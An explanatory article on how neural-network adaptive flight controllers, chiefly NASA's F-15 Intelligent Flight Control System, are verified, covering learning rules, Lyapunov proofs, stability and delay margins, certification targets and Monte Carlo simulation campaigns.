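# Verifying neural-network adaptive flight controllers: what Monte Carlo testing can and cannot show

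## What is a neural-network adaptive flight controller, and what must be shown before it flies?

A flight controller is the software that turns a pilot's commands into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces, the hinged or pivoting parts that make it pitch, roll and yaw. Engineers usually choose a controller's settings before flight and leave them unchanged, but an adaptive controller changes its own settings while the aircraft flies. In a neural-network adaptive controller, these settings are the weights of a neural network, which are multipliers in a mathematical function that computes a correction from sensor readings and commands. The purpose is to keep the aircraft controllable after damage or a failure that nobody planned for.

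NASA and Boeing ran the Intelligent Flight Control System programme from 1999 to 2009, using a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Neural network-based flight control systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) calls it the largest project in the field. In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified no adaptive flight controller for the national airspace when *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reviewed the obstacles. Jacklin wrote that this was because nobody had yet settled how to show that such a controller was safe.

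### Feedback, gains and gain scheduling

Flight controllers work by feedback. Sensors measure what the aircraft is doing, and the controller compares the measurement with what the pilot asked for. The difference, called the error, determines how the control surfaces move next, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which here is the aircraft with its sensors and its actuators, the devices that move the surfaces.

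The most widely used feedback controller adds three terms: one proportional to the error, one to the error's running total and one to its rate of change. The multipliers on those terms are called gains. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that if the gains are too high, the controller over-corrects repeatedly and its commands oscillate wildly; if they are too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly or even becomes unstable. When the gains are fixed, engineers have well-understood methods for calculating which values are safe.

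One set of gains rarely suits a whole flight, since a degree of elevator deflection has much more effect at high speed than at low speed. With gain scheduling, engineers instead design a set of gains for each of a number of flight conditions, and the flight computer selects or interpolates between the sets according to airspeed, altitude and configuration. The controller is fixed at any one condition, so engineers can test each set separately. Calise and Rysdyk, in *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, warn that the combined controller may lack the good properties it has at each design point. The method still has a long record of success, and Jacklin thinks a fine enough grid of design points can handle virtually any set of conditions that engineers define in advance.

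Damage is hard to define in advance. The F-15's stabilators, its moving tail surfaces, provide most of its pitch and roll control. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that when one of them jams, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a significant roll. The surface could jam at any angle and at any speed, perhaps with part of a wing missing. A schedule that covered all this would need, in Jacklin's words, "infinite sets of conditions". It would also need a way to tell which kind of damage had occurred, which can't be inferred from airspeed and altitude.

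### The F-15 controller, step by step

NASA's F-15 had canards, extra surfaces ahead of the wings. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues explain that moving the canards changes the airflow over the wing, so engineers could imitate wing damage on an intact aircraft. They imitated a jammed tail by commanding one stabilator to hold a fixed position. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues give the equations of the second-generation controller, which began flying in 2006. The following example traces one pass through its roll loop, using invented numbers.

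1. **Pilot command.** The pilot moves the stick sideways to ask for a roll rate of 20 degrees per second.
2. **Reference model.** No aircraft reaches a new roll rate instantly, so a simple formula, the reference model, converts the request into a smooth response of the sort pilots prefer. The desired acceleration is the gap between the requested rate and the current desired rate, divided by a time constant. If the desired rate has reached 12 and the time constant is half a second, the desired acceleration is (20 − 12) / 0.5 = 16 degrees per second squared.
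3. **Tracking error.** The sensors report a roll rate of 10, so the tracking error is 12 − 10 = 2 degrees per second.
4. **Fixed-gain correction.** A conventional controller multiplies the error and its running total by fixed gains. Say this comes to 6, which raises the demanded acceleration to 22.
5. **Network correction.** The neural network contributes another 3, for a total of 25.
6. **Dynamic inversion.** The software now runs a model of the aircraft backwards, from the desired motion to the surface movement that should produce it. Suppose that in the model each degree of aileron gives 5 degrees per second squared, while air resistance to the roll takes away 20. The ailerons then have to supply 45, and the command is 9 degrees.

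If the controller's model of the aircraft were perfect, the aircraft would follow the reference model, and steps 4 and 5 would have nothing to correct. The F-15's inversion started from constant aerodynamic values for one fixed flight condition, so it was imperfect even on a healthy aircraft. If damage cut the effect of each degree of aileron from 5 to 4, nine degrees would yield 36 − 20 = 16 instead of 25. For the moment, that would be just enough to keep pace with the reference model but not to catch up, so the error would stay at 2.

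The network's job is to remove such a lasting error. The F-15 had three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, with six, seven and ten inputs: sensor readings, control commands and a constant. Each network multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the results. With one weight per input, that makes 23 weights in all. Eighty times a second, the software changes each of them by a rule of this form:

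new weight = old weight + learning rate × error × input

For example, a single roll input of 0.5 with a weight of 6 supplies the 3 units of correction in step 5. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an error of 2, the new weight is 6 + 0.05 × 2 × 0.5 = 6.05, and the correction rises to 3.025. If the error and the input stay the same for one second, 80 such steps raise the weight to 10 and the correction to 5. The rule includes the input to apportion the change among the weights. A weight whose input is near zero has contributed almost nothing to the command, so it hardly changes.

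The F-15's actual learning rule used an error term that combined the tracking error with its running total, and a damping term that held back the growth of the weights. (The published equations subtract the network's output from the command and put a minus sign in the learning rule; the two signs cancel.) Learning stopped inside a dead zone, a band of small errors. Burken and colleagues set the width of this band at 120 percent of the error signal from a healthy aircraft in the simulator, and they capped the size of the weights. A higher learning rate speeds adaptation, but the weights may then spike or change sign before they settle, and those jumps pass directly into the commands.

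Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, including two of the project's pilots, describe the network as software that alters the flight control gains. The network added a correction instead of changing the gains directly, but its inputs included the output of the fixed-gain controller, so increasing the weight on that input had much the same effect as increasing the gain.

The scheme helped in simulation. Burken and colleagues inserted failures 11 seconds into simulated flights at Mach 0.7 and about 6,100 metres. After a canard failure, the aircraft without the network stayed stable but overshot two or three times. With the network, it was better damped and followed the commanded pitch rate closely by the third stick input. With a jammed stabilator, the network cut the disturbance in vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40 percent. The simulations used prerecorded stick movements at one flight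 condition, so no pilot was reacting to the aircraft. In later flights with a jammed stabilator, the same design was prone to oscillations between pilot and aircraft.

### Direct or indirect, learning or frozen

The second-generation F-15 controller uses direct adaptation, in which the error changes the correction to the command without the software identifying what has broken. In indirect adaptation, a learning algorithm first estimates the aircraft's parameters, such as the pitching moment that a degree of stabilator now produces, and a control law uses the estimates. NASA's first-generation system was based on this kind of parameter identification.

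Direct adaptation needs no diagnosis, which is an advantage. But according to Emami and colleagues, designers tend to raise the learning rate to get a quick response, which can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the aircraft model leaves out. Indirect adaptation gives engineers physical quantities to inspect, but when control is already good, the commands barely vary, and the algorithm may start fitting its estimates to sensor noise. For designs that start from a model of the aircraft, Emami and colleagues find no fundamental difference between direct and indirect adaptation in the rules that update the weights.

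The programme's first flights, in 1999, used networks that engineers had trained beforehand to estimate the aircraft's parameters. These networks were frozen, meaning their weights did not change in flight. By 2003, another network was refining those estimates by updating its weights during flight (online learning). The controller did not use the refined estimates, so Emami and colleagues do not count the system at that stage as truly adaptive.

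Whether the network keeps learning in flight matters more for testing than whether the controller is direct or indirect. A frozen network may be hard to interpret, but the function that engineers test on the ground is the same one that flies. A network that learns online changes during the flight, so the function it computes forty minutes in depends on what has happened up to then.

### The same code, a different flight

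Nothing in the rule above is random. Engineers sometimes call learning controllers non-deterministic, as Jacklin does, but the word is too strong for a rule like this one. Jacklin and colleagues accept that adaptive software behaves identically if it gets the same inputs from the same starting conditions. But the starting conditions include the weights, and the inputs include every gust and every movement of the stick.

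In the roll example, two aircraft running the same code can respond differently. If one has just spent a second with an error of 2, its weight is now 10, while the other's is still 6. For the same input of 0.5, the first network adds 5 units of roll acceleration and the second adds 3, so the ailerons move differently even though the sensor and stick readings are the same.

In some networks, the starting point can also determine whether learning settles on the right weights. Jacklin and colleagues illustrate this with a curve of error against a single weight, which has a shallow dip and a deeper one. An algorithm that always moves downhill will stop in the shallow dip if it starts on that side. This is less of a concern for the F-15's networks, whose output is a plain weighted sum. Their weights still depend on the flight history, because they change only when the flying exercises the networks'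 inputs. An hour of gentle cruising leaves different weights from an hour of hard rolling. Engineers can't avoid the problem by always starting from the same point, since a pilot may switch adaptation on, or a computer may restart, mid-flight.

A system's state space is the set of all combinations of values its changing quantities can take. For an aircraft with a fixed controller, these quantities include speed, altitude, attitude, rotation rates, surface positions and the controller's running totals. The F-15's networks add 23 weights.

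### Verification, validation and the one-in-a-billion target

Before a controller flies, engineers have to verify and validate it. Verification checks that the system does what its specification says. Validation checks that a system built to that specification does what is needed in real use. Usage varies, and Jacklin applies "validation" to tests of the finished code against its requirements. Suppose a specification requires the aircraft's roll rate to stay within some margin of the reference model's after a stabilator jams. Engineers verify the controller by testing that it keeps the roll rate within that margin. If the pilot still cannot hold formation with another aircraft, the requirement was wrong, and validation should have caught the error.

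Larson, Burken and colleagues describe how NASA did this for the F-15 in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The team wrote its absolute requirements as "shall statements", scripted a simulator test for each, and had a test conductor and a witness mark the result pass or fail. This procedure is standard, but Jacklin considers it harder to decide what the statements should require, because the usual measures of a fixed controller's stability margins do not apply to one whose gains or weights are changing.

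The usual safety target for airliners is that a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems meet the safety rules, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. The average probability is the number of occurrences predicted over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by all the hours they fly.

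The figure applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness reconstructs it by dividing an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems among an assumed 100 conditions that could each be fatal. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours. At one occurrence per billion hours, the expected number of occurrences of any one condition over the fleet's life is 0.09.

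The FAA treats the number as a guideline, and a calculation that meets it is not necessarily sufficient evidence. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The guidance covers transport airplanes, so it would apply to an adaptive controller on an airliner but not to one on a research fighter like NASA's F-15. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of systems with complex functions may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would require too many tests.

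## Why does the evidence rest on simulation rather than on proof?

Conventional flight controllers also have more possible states than anyone can test. Engineers can approve them because they can calculate how the controllers will behave in untested cases. If the gains are fixed, a few lines of mathematics describe the response to a disturbance of any size at a given flight condition. Theorists had been working on stability proofs for adaptive controllers for nearly five decades when Jacklin reviewed the field in 2008. They had real results, but the proofs depend on assumptions that a damaged aircraft may not satisfy, and they leave out some quantities that engineers need.

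### Gain and phase margins

A feedback loop can become unstable if its corrections are too strong, too weak or too late. Engineers use two numbers to measure how far a loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the corrections can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation whose full cycle is 360 degrees. A correction that arrives half a cycle late strengthens the oscillation it should remove. Nguyen and Boskovic note in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control* that the US military specification MIL-F-9490 typically requires a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two.

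Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues work through an example in *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*. Let x be a deviation from steady flight that, left alone, grows at a rate equal to its own size. If the controller pushes back with k times x, the deviation changes at the rate x − kx. With k = 2, the deviation dies away, and k can fall by a factor of two before the push only just balances the growth. The correction can also arrive up to 0.604 seconds late, which corresponds to a phase margin of 60 degrees. With k = 8, the same formula for the delay limit gives only 0.18 seconds, because a stronger correction does more harm when it is late.

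These limits apply to deviations of any size, as long as the equation describes the aircraft. But the growth rate in the equation depends on speed, altitude and loading, so engineers repeat the calculation at each design point of a gain schedule and clear the controller one flight condition at a time.

In an adaptive controller, k changes during the flight, and the margin changes with it. Jacklin concludes that the two terms "have no meaning because the system is never constant", but Nguyen and colleagues say engineers can still calculate margins after switching the adaptation off or once the weights have settled. Neither condition holds in the first seconds after damage, when the weights change fastest. A calculation for one frozen value of k also leaves out the learning, which is a second feedback loop from the error to the command, with its own lag.

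### A proof for the simplest case

For systems that keep changing, theorists instead look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, and show that it never grows. The method is easiest to follow with one changing quantity and one adjustable gain. In the equations below, x' is the rate of change of x.

- Aircraft: x' = ax + u, where u is the control and a is a constant that the designer does not know.
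- Reference model: xm' = −m xm + r, where r is the pilot's command and m is a positive number that sets the speed of the response.
- Controller: u = −kx + r.
- Tracking error: e = x − xm.
- Learning rule: k' = g e x, where g is the learning rate.

This is the continuous form of the F-15's "learning rate × error × input". The error here is actual minus desired instead of desired minus actual, and the controller subtracts kx instead of adding it, so the two sign changes cancel.

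A designer who knew a would simply set k to a + m. The aircraft's equation would become x' = −mx + r, which is the reference model. Call this ideal gain k*. Subtracting the reference model from the aircraft's equation gives the behaviour of the error:

e' = −m e − (k − k*) x

The Lyapunov function adds up the squared tracking error and the squared error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

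V' = e e' + (k − k*) k'/g = −m e² − (k − k*) e x + (k − k*) e x = −m e²

The designer chose the learning rule so that the last two terms cancel. The rule contains neither a nor k*, so the controller can use it without their values.

Since V never grows, the tracking error and the gain stay bounded. If the pilot's commands are also bounded, so are xm and x. V falls at the rate m e² and can't go below zero, so the integral of the squared error over all time is finite. Since the error also cannot change arbitrarily fast, it tends to zero.

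This proof covers every starting point and every value of a, which no number of simulated flights could do. It still holds if damage suddenly changes a, because k* jumps and V jumps to a new finite value, then falls again. Jacklin objects that such a proof gives no information about stability if damage alters the mathematical representation of the aircraft. He is right where damage changes the form of the equation, for example by making a control surface act in the opposite direction, but too pessimistic where it only changes a.

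The proof leaves open how large a deviation grows before it decays and where the gain settles. For example, let a = 1 and m = 1, so the ideal gain is 2. The controller starts with k = 0.5, the pilot commands nothing, and a gust leaves x at 0.1. Because k is below 1, the deviation grows, and the growing error raises k. The equations can be solved exactly because g x² + (k − a)² stays constant, where g is the learning rate. With g = 1, x reaches 0.51, five times the original deviation, before k passes 1. Then x decays to zero, and k settles at 1.51. With g = 100, x peaks at only 0.11 and k settles at 2.12.

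In both cases the error goes to zero, as the proof guarantees, but k does not settle at 2. Learning stops because there is no error left to learn from. After the slow adaptation, the next deviation will decay at about half the reference model's speed.

The proof also sets no time limit on learning. Jacklin and colleagues point out that the theory gives no way to calculate how long the error will take to come within its bounds, and that a system that flies an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful. In a simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, a controller with one weight and a learning rate of 1 followed a gentle sine-wave command, and the weight took about 40 seconds to reach its correct value.

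The proof also doesn't show how close the controller is to instability, as Nguyen (2018) stresses in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*. It gives V' = −m e² for learning rates of both 1 and 100, although those two controllers tolerate very different delays.

### What it takes to learn the right weights

In the worked case, k settled at the wrong value because x had gone to zero. To bring k to k*, the commands have to keep the average of x² above some positive number over every time window of some fixed length. Control theorists call this condition persistent excitation. With several weights, the inputs must also vary independently of each other, and the F-15's yaw network would need ten such inputs.

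Jacklin gives the example of two accelerometers on the same wing that measure the same acceleration. Suppose the correct command requires their two weights to add up to 6. Weights of 3 and 3 work, as do 10 and −4, and both pairs give the same tracking error. They behave differently only when a sensor fails. If the first accelerometer fails, the remaining weight is 3 with the first pair and −4 with the second, which gives the correction the wrong sign.

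Good control makes the problem worse, because an aircraft that follows its commands closely gives the algorithm little to learn from. Engineers can add a small test signal to the commands, though this makes flight less steady. They can also switch learning off when the error is small. Jacklin and colleagues regard both as ad hoc fixes that are very difficult to verify by analysis.

In networks with hidden layers, where the outputs of some weighted sums feed others, learning can stop in a shallow dip in the error curve before it reaches the best solution. According to Jacklin and colleagues, such networks often have more parameters than the controlled system has degrees of freedom, in which case there are usually many locally best solutions. In 2018, Nguyen still knew of no analytical or formal method to verify that the parameters reach the correct solution within a given time.

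Jacklin says the key step of any verification plan is to show that the algorithm learns correctly and fast enough. The scalar proof shows that an aircraft can follow its present commands perfectly with the wrong gain, so tracking does not require correct weights. But engineers need correct weights to predict how the controller will behave in the next manoeuvre or after the next failure, and certification depends on such predictions. Jacklin suggests testing the learning algorithm separately, on contrived aircraft models that have one known solution. He accepts that this would not verify networks with more weights than the problem determines.

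### Disturbances, noise and delay

The proof assumed that nothing acts on the aircraft except its controls. A gust or other disturbance d changes the aircraft's equation to x' = ax + u + d, and the result becomes

V' = −m e² + e d

When the error is smaller than d/m, V can grow. The gain k does not appear in this expression, so nothing prevents k from growing, a problem theorists call parameter drift. Nguyen gives an example in which the disturbance and the control signal stay bounded while the adaptive parameter grows without bound.

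Sensor noise makes the gain k drift upward. If the pilot commands nothing, the desired value of x is zero, so the controller uses the measured x as both the error and the input. The learning rule then changes k at a rate equal to the learning rate g times the square of the measurement. A square is never negative, so k can only rise. If the noise fluctuates rapidly with a typical size of 0.1 and g is 1, k rises by about 0.01 per second, which takes it from 2 to about 8 after ten minutes of quiet cruising. The pilot notices nothing, but by the earlier formula the tolerated delay has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.18 seconds.

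Every real aircraft has some delay, because computers take time to calculate and actuators take time to move. It also has unmodelled dynamics, behaviour the designer's equations leave out. Nguyen and colleagues list structural flexing, the pilot's reactions and unsteady airflow near the stall among these dynamics. Many of these effects make the response lag, much as a delay does. Researchers therefore often replace the phase margin with the time delay margin, the longest delay the loop can have before it becomes unstable.

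A higher learning rate can reduce that margin. The gain is a running total of past errors, so it lags behind the present one. Faster learning increases the share of the command that comes from this lagging total, and the loop reacts at a higher frequency. The same delay then takes up a larger part of each cycle. For the scalar example, with the pilot holding x steady at 1 and k close to its ideal value, the standard calculation for small deviations gives these margins:

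| Learning rate g | Phase margin | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 60° | 0.60 s |
| 1 | 46° | 0.44 s |
| 10 | 18° | 0.09 s |
| 100 | 6° | 0.01 s |

With a learning rate of 100, the controller limited the effect of the gust in the earlier example to 0.11. Here, a delay of a hundredth of a second is enough to destabilise the same controller. The Lyapunov proof applies equally to the last three rows because its equations contain no delay.

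The margin also depends on how the pilot flies, and with the same settings the controller has a smaller margin in a hard manoeuvre than in gentle flight. In the calculation behind the table, the learning rate appears only in the product g x², so holding x at 2 has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues likewise find that stability depends on the learning rate multiplied by the mean square of the aircraft's state.

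Nguyen and Boskovic found a similar decline for a simulated twin-engine aircraft that had lost a quarter of its left wing. They approximated the adaptive controller by a linear one over the first five seconds and calculated the phase margin of the pitch loop. The margin fell from 64 degrees at a learning rate of 10 to 53 at 100, 25 at 1,000 and 8 at 10,000. To keep the customary 45 degrees, they had to limit the rate to 212. Direct adaptation at 10,000 tracked the commands more closely than the controller without adaptation, but with high-frequency oscillations. At 212 the oscillations disappeared, but direct adaptation on its own now produced large initial swings in roll and yaw. Nguyen cites the crash of an X-15, a NASA rocket plane, as a warning example of lost robustness.

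### Repairs and their price

Adaptive-control theorists know these weaknesses well and have changed the learning rule in several ways to restore the bounds. The F-15 used two of these changes. One is the dead zone, which stops learning whenever the error is smaller than the largest possible d/m. V can then grow only while the gain is constant, so the drift ends. The designer has to know how large the disturbances can get and accept that errors inside the zone will remain.

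Designers can also limit the weights. Projection, the formal version, keeps k within a range set in advance. The proof then holds only if k* lies inside that range, which is hard to guarantee for damage that nobody foresaw. A wider range covers more kinds of damage but also admits gains at which the aircraft tolerates little delay.

The sigma modification adds a leak that continually pulls the gain towards zero:

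k' = g (e x − σ k)

This stops noise from driving the gain up indefinitely, but the leak also acts when the gain is right. In the scalar example with a steady command of 1 and σ = 0.1, k settles at 1.86 instead of 2, and x settles at 1.16 instead of 1. If the pilot commands zero, the leak lowers k until the aircraft becomes unstable. The deviation then grows until learning balances the leak, and x settles at about 0.32 instead of 0. The e modification multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so the leak is small while the controller is tracking well.

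Optimal control modification uses a leak that depends on how strongly the inputs vary. Nguyen proves in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* that the tracking error then stays within a bound, though it need not go to zero. In the limit of very fast learning, a suitably tuned controller of this kind avoids the oscillation that otherwise comes with a high learning rate. That result assumes persistent excitation, which a long cruise may not provide.

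Nguyen later recovered classical stability margins. *Asymptotic Linearity of Optimal Control Modification Adaptive Law with Analytical Stability Margins* gives formulas for phase and delay margins. They apply if the unknown part of the aircraft's behaviour is linear and enters through the same channel as the control, so that the control can cancel it. *Verifiable Adaptive Control with Analytical Stability Margins by Optimal Control Modification* gives a lower bound on the delay margin, assuming a linear aircraft and fast adaptation. A missing piece of wing or an actuator at its limit can violate the linearity assumption.

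L1 adaptive control combines fast learning with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid oscillations from the correction before it reaches the control surfaces. *Verifiable Adaptive Control Solutions for Flight Control Applications*, a paper by proponents of the method, claims guaranteed bounds on the transient behaviour of both the aircraft and the commands, and a delay margin that stays above zero however fast the controller adapts. It also presents the method as a promising basis for verification tools.

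Nguyen agrees that the filter prevents the high-frequency oscillations but points out that the controller no longer preserves the original reference model and has to reconstruct one with a predictor. The filter protects the delay margin by holding back rapid corrections, some of which the aircraft may need right after damage. Widening the filter restores them but reduces the margin. Theorists disagree on whether the filter solves the problem of fast adaptation or moves it into the choice of filter. For certification, showing that the margin is above zero is not enough in any case. An engineer needs to know its size for a given aircraft, which depends on the filter and on how much uncertainty the designer allowed for.

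Proven margins can also be too pessimistic to use. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier method that estimated the delay margin by combining a Lyapunov proof with an approximate formula for the delay. Even for a controller with one weight, its result differed from the simulated margin by a factor of at least a thousand. Their own method approximates the learning rule by a linear one over short time windows. Across a range of aircraft parameters, the simulated margins were about 20 to 30 percent larger than its estimates.

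Engineers who use that method still have to run simulations. It calculates the margin for a window of time from data collected during that window, and the result depends on an unknown aircraft parameter. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the calculation for all physically possible values of that parameter, which again means working through many cases.

### Jacklin's case for simulation

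Jacklin considered it "highly possible" that Lyapunov analysis would never provide the assurance needed for certification, and thought high-fidelity simulation was the most likely alternative. One reason was that DO-178B, the software guidance the FAA then used, gave certification credit for high-fidelity simulation as well as for flight tests. Simulation was also safer than flight tests for studying severe damage, such as a broken wing.

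His technical reason was that simulation can include what the proofs leave out. Noise, test signals and rules for switching off learning are hard to analyse together but relatively easy to simulate. Jacklin and colleagues mention a stuck rudder, which adds a constant push to one side that a linear model cannot express. A simulator can also include the actual flight computer and a human pilot. Simulation shows how long adaptation takes and how large the error becomes during it. Engineers already depended on simulation to choose the learning rate, because rates that looked optimal in theory often led to oscillations.

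Jacklin also argued that most engineers find Lyapunov proofs hard to understand, and that a proof only specialists can follow may not convince a certification official. This is the weakest part of his case, because it concerns the officials' training rather than the strength of the evidence, and an authority could hire specialists. Computers had also begun to do part of the search for Lyapunov functions, although Jacklin notes that the proofs still need a polynomial model of the aircraft.

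Like a proof, a simulation describes a model, so if the real actuators are slower than the modelled ones, a proof and a million simulated flights can be wrong in the same way. But a simulation can use a much more detailed model. Jacklin accepts that developers would have to demonstrate the simulator's fidelity, and he complains that the field has no common simulation models. He also worries about tuning by trial and error, because it leaves engineers with no predefined values to test against, and he rejects sparse test campaigns that leave large parts of the state space unexplored. He claims that simulation is more likely than proof to lead to certification, but he does not consider the simulations of his day sufficient.

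Later work from the same NASA centre supports his doubts about proof more than his hopes for simulation. In 2009, Nguyen and colleagues called simulation the most direct way to find a delay margin, but they did not expect authorities to accept simulated margins while analytical tools were lacking. *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges of Neural Net Adaptive Flight Control* (Nguyen and Jacklin, 2010) again treated stability and convergence as open challenges and proposed changes to the learning law.

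By 2018, DO-178C had replaced DO-178B and still gave credit for high-fidelity simulation. Nguyen repeated Jacklin's list of certification gaps almost unchanged and reported that no adaptive flight control software had yet been certified for commercial airspace. There were still no standard benchmark simulations. Nguyen called the lack of mature tools for stability analysis perhaps one of the biggest barriers, and said that simulations may reveal problems but can never prove that none remain. Nguyen advised designers to use as few adaptive parameters as possible and to combine formal and analytical methods with simulation and flight tests.

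## How is a Monte Carlo campaign run, and can it be exhaustive?

A Monte Carlo campaign repeats a simulated flight many times under different conditions. Engineers choose which conditions vary and by how much, then look for runs that break a requirement. The failures they can find depend on those choices as much as on the number of runs.

### From a list of unknowns to a list of failures

Engineers start by listing what could differ between the simulation and a real flight. The list usually includes airspeed, altitude, mass, centre of gravity, and the aerodynamic coefficients, which express how strongly the air acts on the aircraft. It also covers delays in the computer and actuators, gusts, sensor noise, and the type and timing of any failure. For a controller that learns online, the list should also include the network's initial weights.

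In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) list 13 uncertain quantities for an online-learning controller that they flew on a Cessna Citation II, a small jet. Five concern pitch and eight concern roll and yaw. Among the pitch quantities, the centre of gravity can shift by 5 centimetres either way and the elevator's effectiveness can vary by 10 percent. These ranges suit an intact aircraft, but the F-15's jammed stabilator halved the pitching moment, a change far larger than 10 percent.

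Each quantity also needs a probability distribution. *Pitch Plane Trajectory Tracking Control for Sounding Rockets via Adaptive Feedback Linearization* (2025), which tests an adaptive controller without a neural network, multiplies the rocket's uncertain properties by random numbers from a bell curve centred on 1. For the mass, three standard deviations equal 5 percent, so the mass is off by more than 4 percent in about 2 of every 100 runs. If every value within 5 percent were equally likely, that would happen in about 20. This flat distribution tests extreme values more often, but the bell curve is better for estimating how often the controller will fail, provided it matches the operating distribution, which is the probabilities with which conditions occur in real service.

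In each run, the computer works through the feedback loop in small time steps. At each step it calculates the sensor readings, runs the controller on them, moves the simulated surfaces and works out the aircraft's response. *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) describes such a campaign on a 2001 research model of the F-15's direct adaptive controller. Each run lasted 10 simulated seconds in steps of 0.005 seconds, so the loop repeated 2,000 times. A scripted pilot moved the controls one way and then the other in pitch, roll and yaw at once. The team varied 11 controller settings (eight conventional gains and three learning rates) but not the aircraft or the weather.

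The computer then scores each run against pass criteria. Thompson and colleagues counted a run as failed if the roll rate exceeded 200 degrees per second, the pitch rate exceeded 110 or the yaw rate exceeded 30. A run also failed if the height or the airflow angles jumped implausibly between two steps, or if any output became infinite or undefined. They had no requirements document for the model, so their criteria detect only gross breakdowns.

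The team that flew the F-15 used structural load as one of its criteria for flying a test condition. Larson and colleagues simulated a fault in which the network suddenly commands a large control-surface movement and holds it. They repeated each manoeuvre with the fault starting half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not fly a test condition if the load anywhere on the structure exceeded 80 percent of its design limit, unless the scripted stick movements seemed to be part of the cause and new runs with a pilot's recorded movements stayed within the limit.

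The last step is to examine the failures. Slightly more than half of Thompson and colleagues' 487 runs failed, all with undefined outputs. When one of the conventional roll gains was between 0.54 and 0.60, fewer than a tenth of the runs succeeded, but failures were also common at every other value. When the team repeated the same 487 runs without the neural networks, the undefined outputs disappeared. The campaign had exposed the fault, but the team needed other tools to trace it to the roll network, which passed a number to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting that number fixed the problem.

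Jacklin and colleagues described a tool that NASA was developing to automate much of this work, the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test (ANCT). An engineer enters a minimum, a maximum and a step size for each parameter, along with the pass criteria. ANCT generates the test cases, runs the controller model and stores the results in a database. It can run every combination, draw values at random or use a guided search algorithm. It marks each run as a pass or fail and scores how badly the run violated the criteria, so engineers can rank failures by severity. A publication list from Case Western Reserve University includes a 2005 paper by Soares, Burken and colleagues on applying ANCT to the F-15 project.

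### The ladder of simulators

Engineers can run these tests on several kinds of simulator, and the more realistic ones cost more to use. Jacklin and colleagues rank them roughly as follows:

- A desktop computer with a linear model of the aircraft, for early design work.
- A workstation with nonlinear aerodynamics, actuator behaviour and sensor errors.
- A dedicated simulator, typically with a cockpit.
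- A simulator that includes the actual flight computer, called hardware-in-the-loop.
- The real aircraft on the ground, connected to a simulated flight.
- A moving cockpit, which lets the pilot feel some of the motion.

Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, give the usual rule, which is to use the cheapest, least realistic simulator as much as possible and to test thoroughly at each level before moving up to the next. Some errors appear only at higher levels. Computers differ in how they handle exceptions such as an undefined number, so the fault in the roll network might have had different effects on the flight computer. On the F-15, the data link between computers reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits, and Larson and colleagues note that the hardware results therefore never exactly matched those from the software version.

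Large campaigns have to use simpler simulations, such as desktop models, because a simulator with a real flight computer or a human pilot runs in real time. At that speed, a million runs of a 20-second manoeuvre would take 231 days. Relying on simpler simulations is a particular problem for learning controllers. A fast-learning controller can become unstable with an extra delay of a hundredth of a second, and a desktop model contains only the delays that someone has programmed into it.

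Teams sometimes skip a level. Konatala and colleagues planned hardware-in-the-loop tests for the Citation but lacked the aircraft model in the form the flight software needed. They checked the interfaces on the ground and then flew, and the responses in flight resembled the simulated ones. NASA made a similar comparison by feeding stick and pedal movements from an F-15 flight with a jammed stabilator back into the simulator. The motions matched closely, and the only mismatch was in the yaw network's output, which was very small. These comparisons support the simulators for the manoeuvres flown, but cannot confirm their accuracy for damage that nobody has flown with.

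### Grids, random draws and Latin hypercubes

Once engineers have a range for each parameter, they have to choose which combinations to run. In grid testing, they pick a few fixed values of each parameter and run every combination. Jacklin calls this procedure Monte Carlo analysis, with values spaced evenly or packed more closely around the expected one. His example has three parameters with five values each, and he gives the number of runs as 3⁵ = 243, but it should be 5³ = 125. His formula gives too many runs here but far too few when there are many parameters. For 20 parameters with five values each, it gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million runs, when the correct number is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

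| Parameters | Runs with five values each | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 3,125 | 52 minutes |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 113 days |
| 15 | 31 billion | 967 years |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 3 million years |

A thousand computers would finish the ten-parameter grid in under three hours, but they would need 3,000 years for the 20-parameter one.

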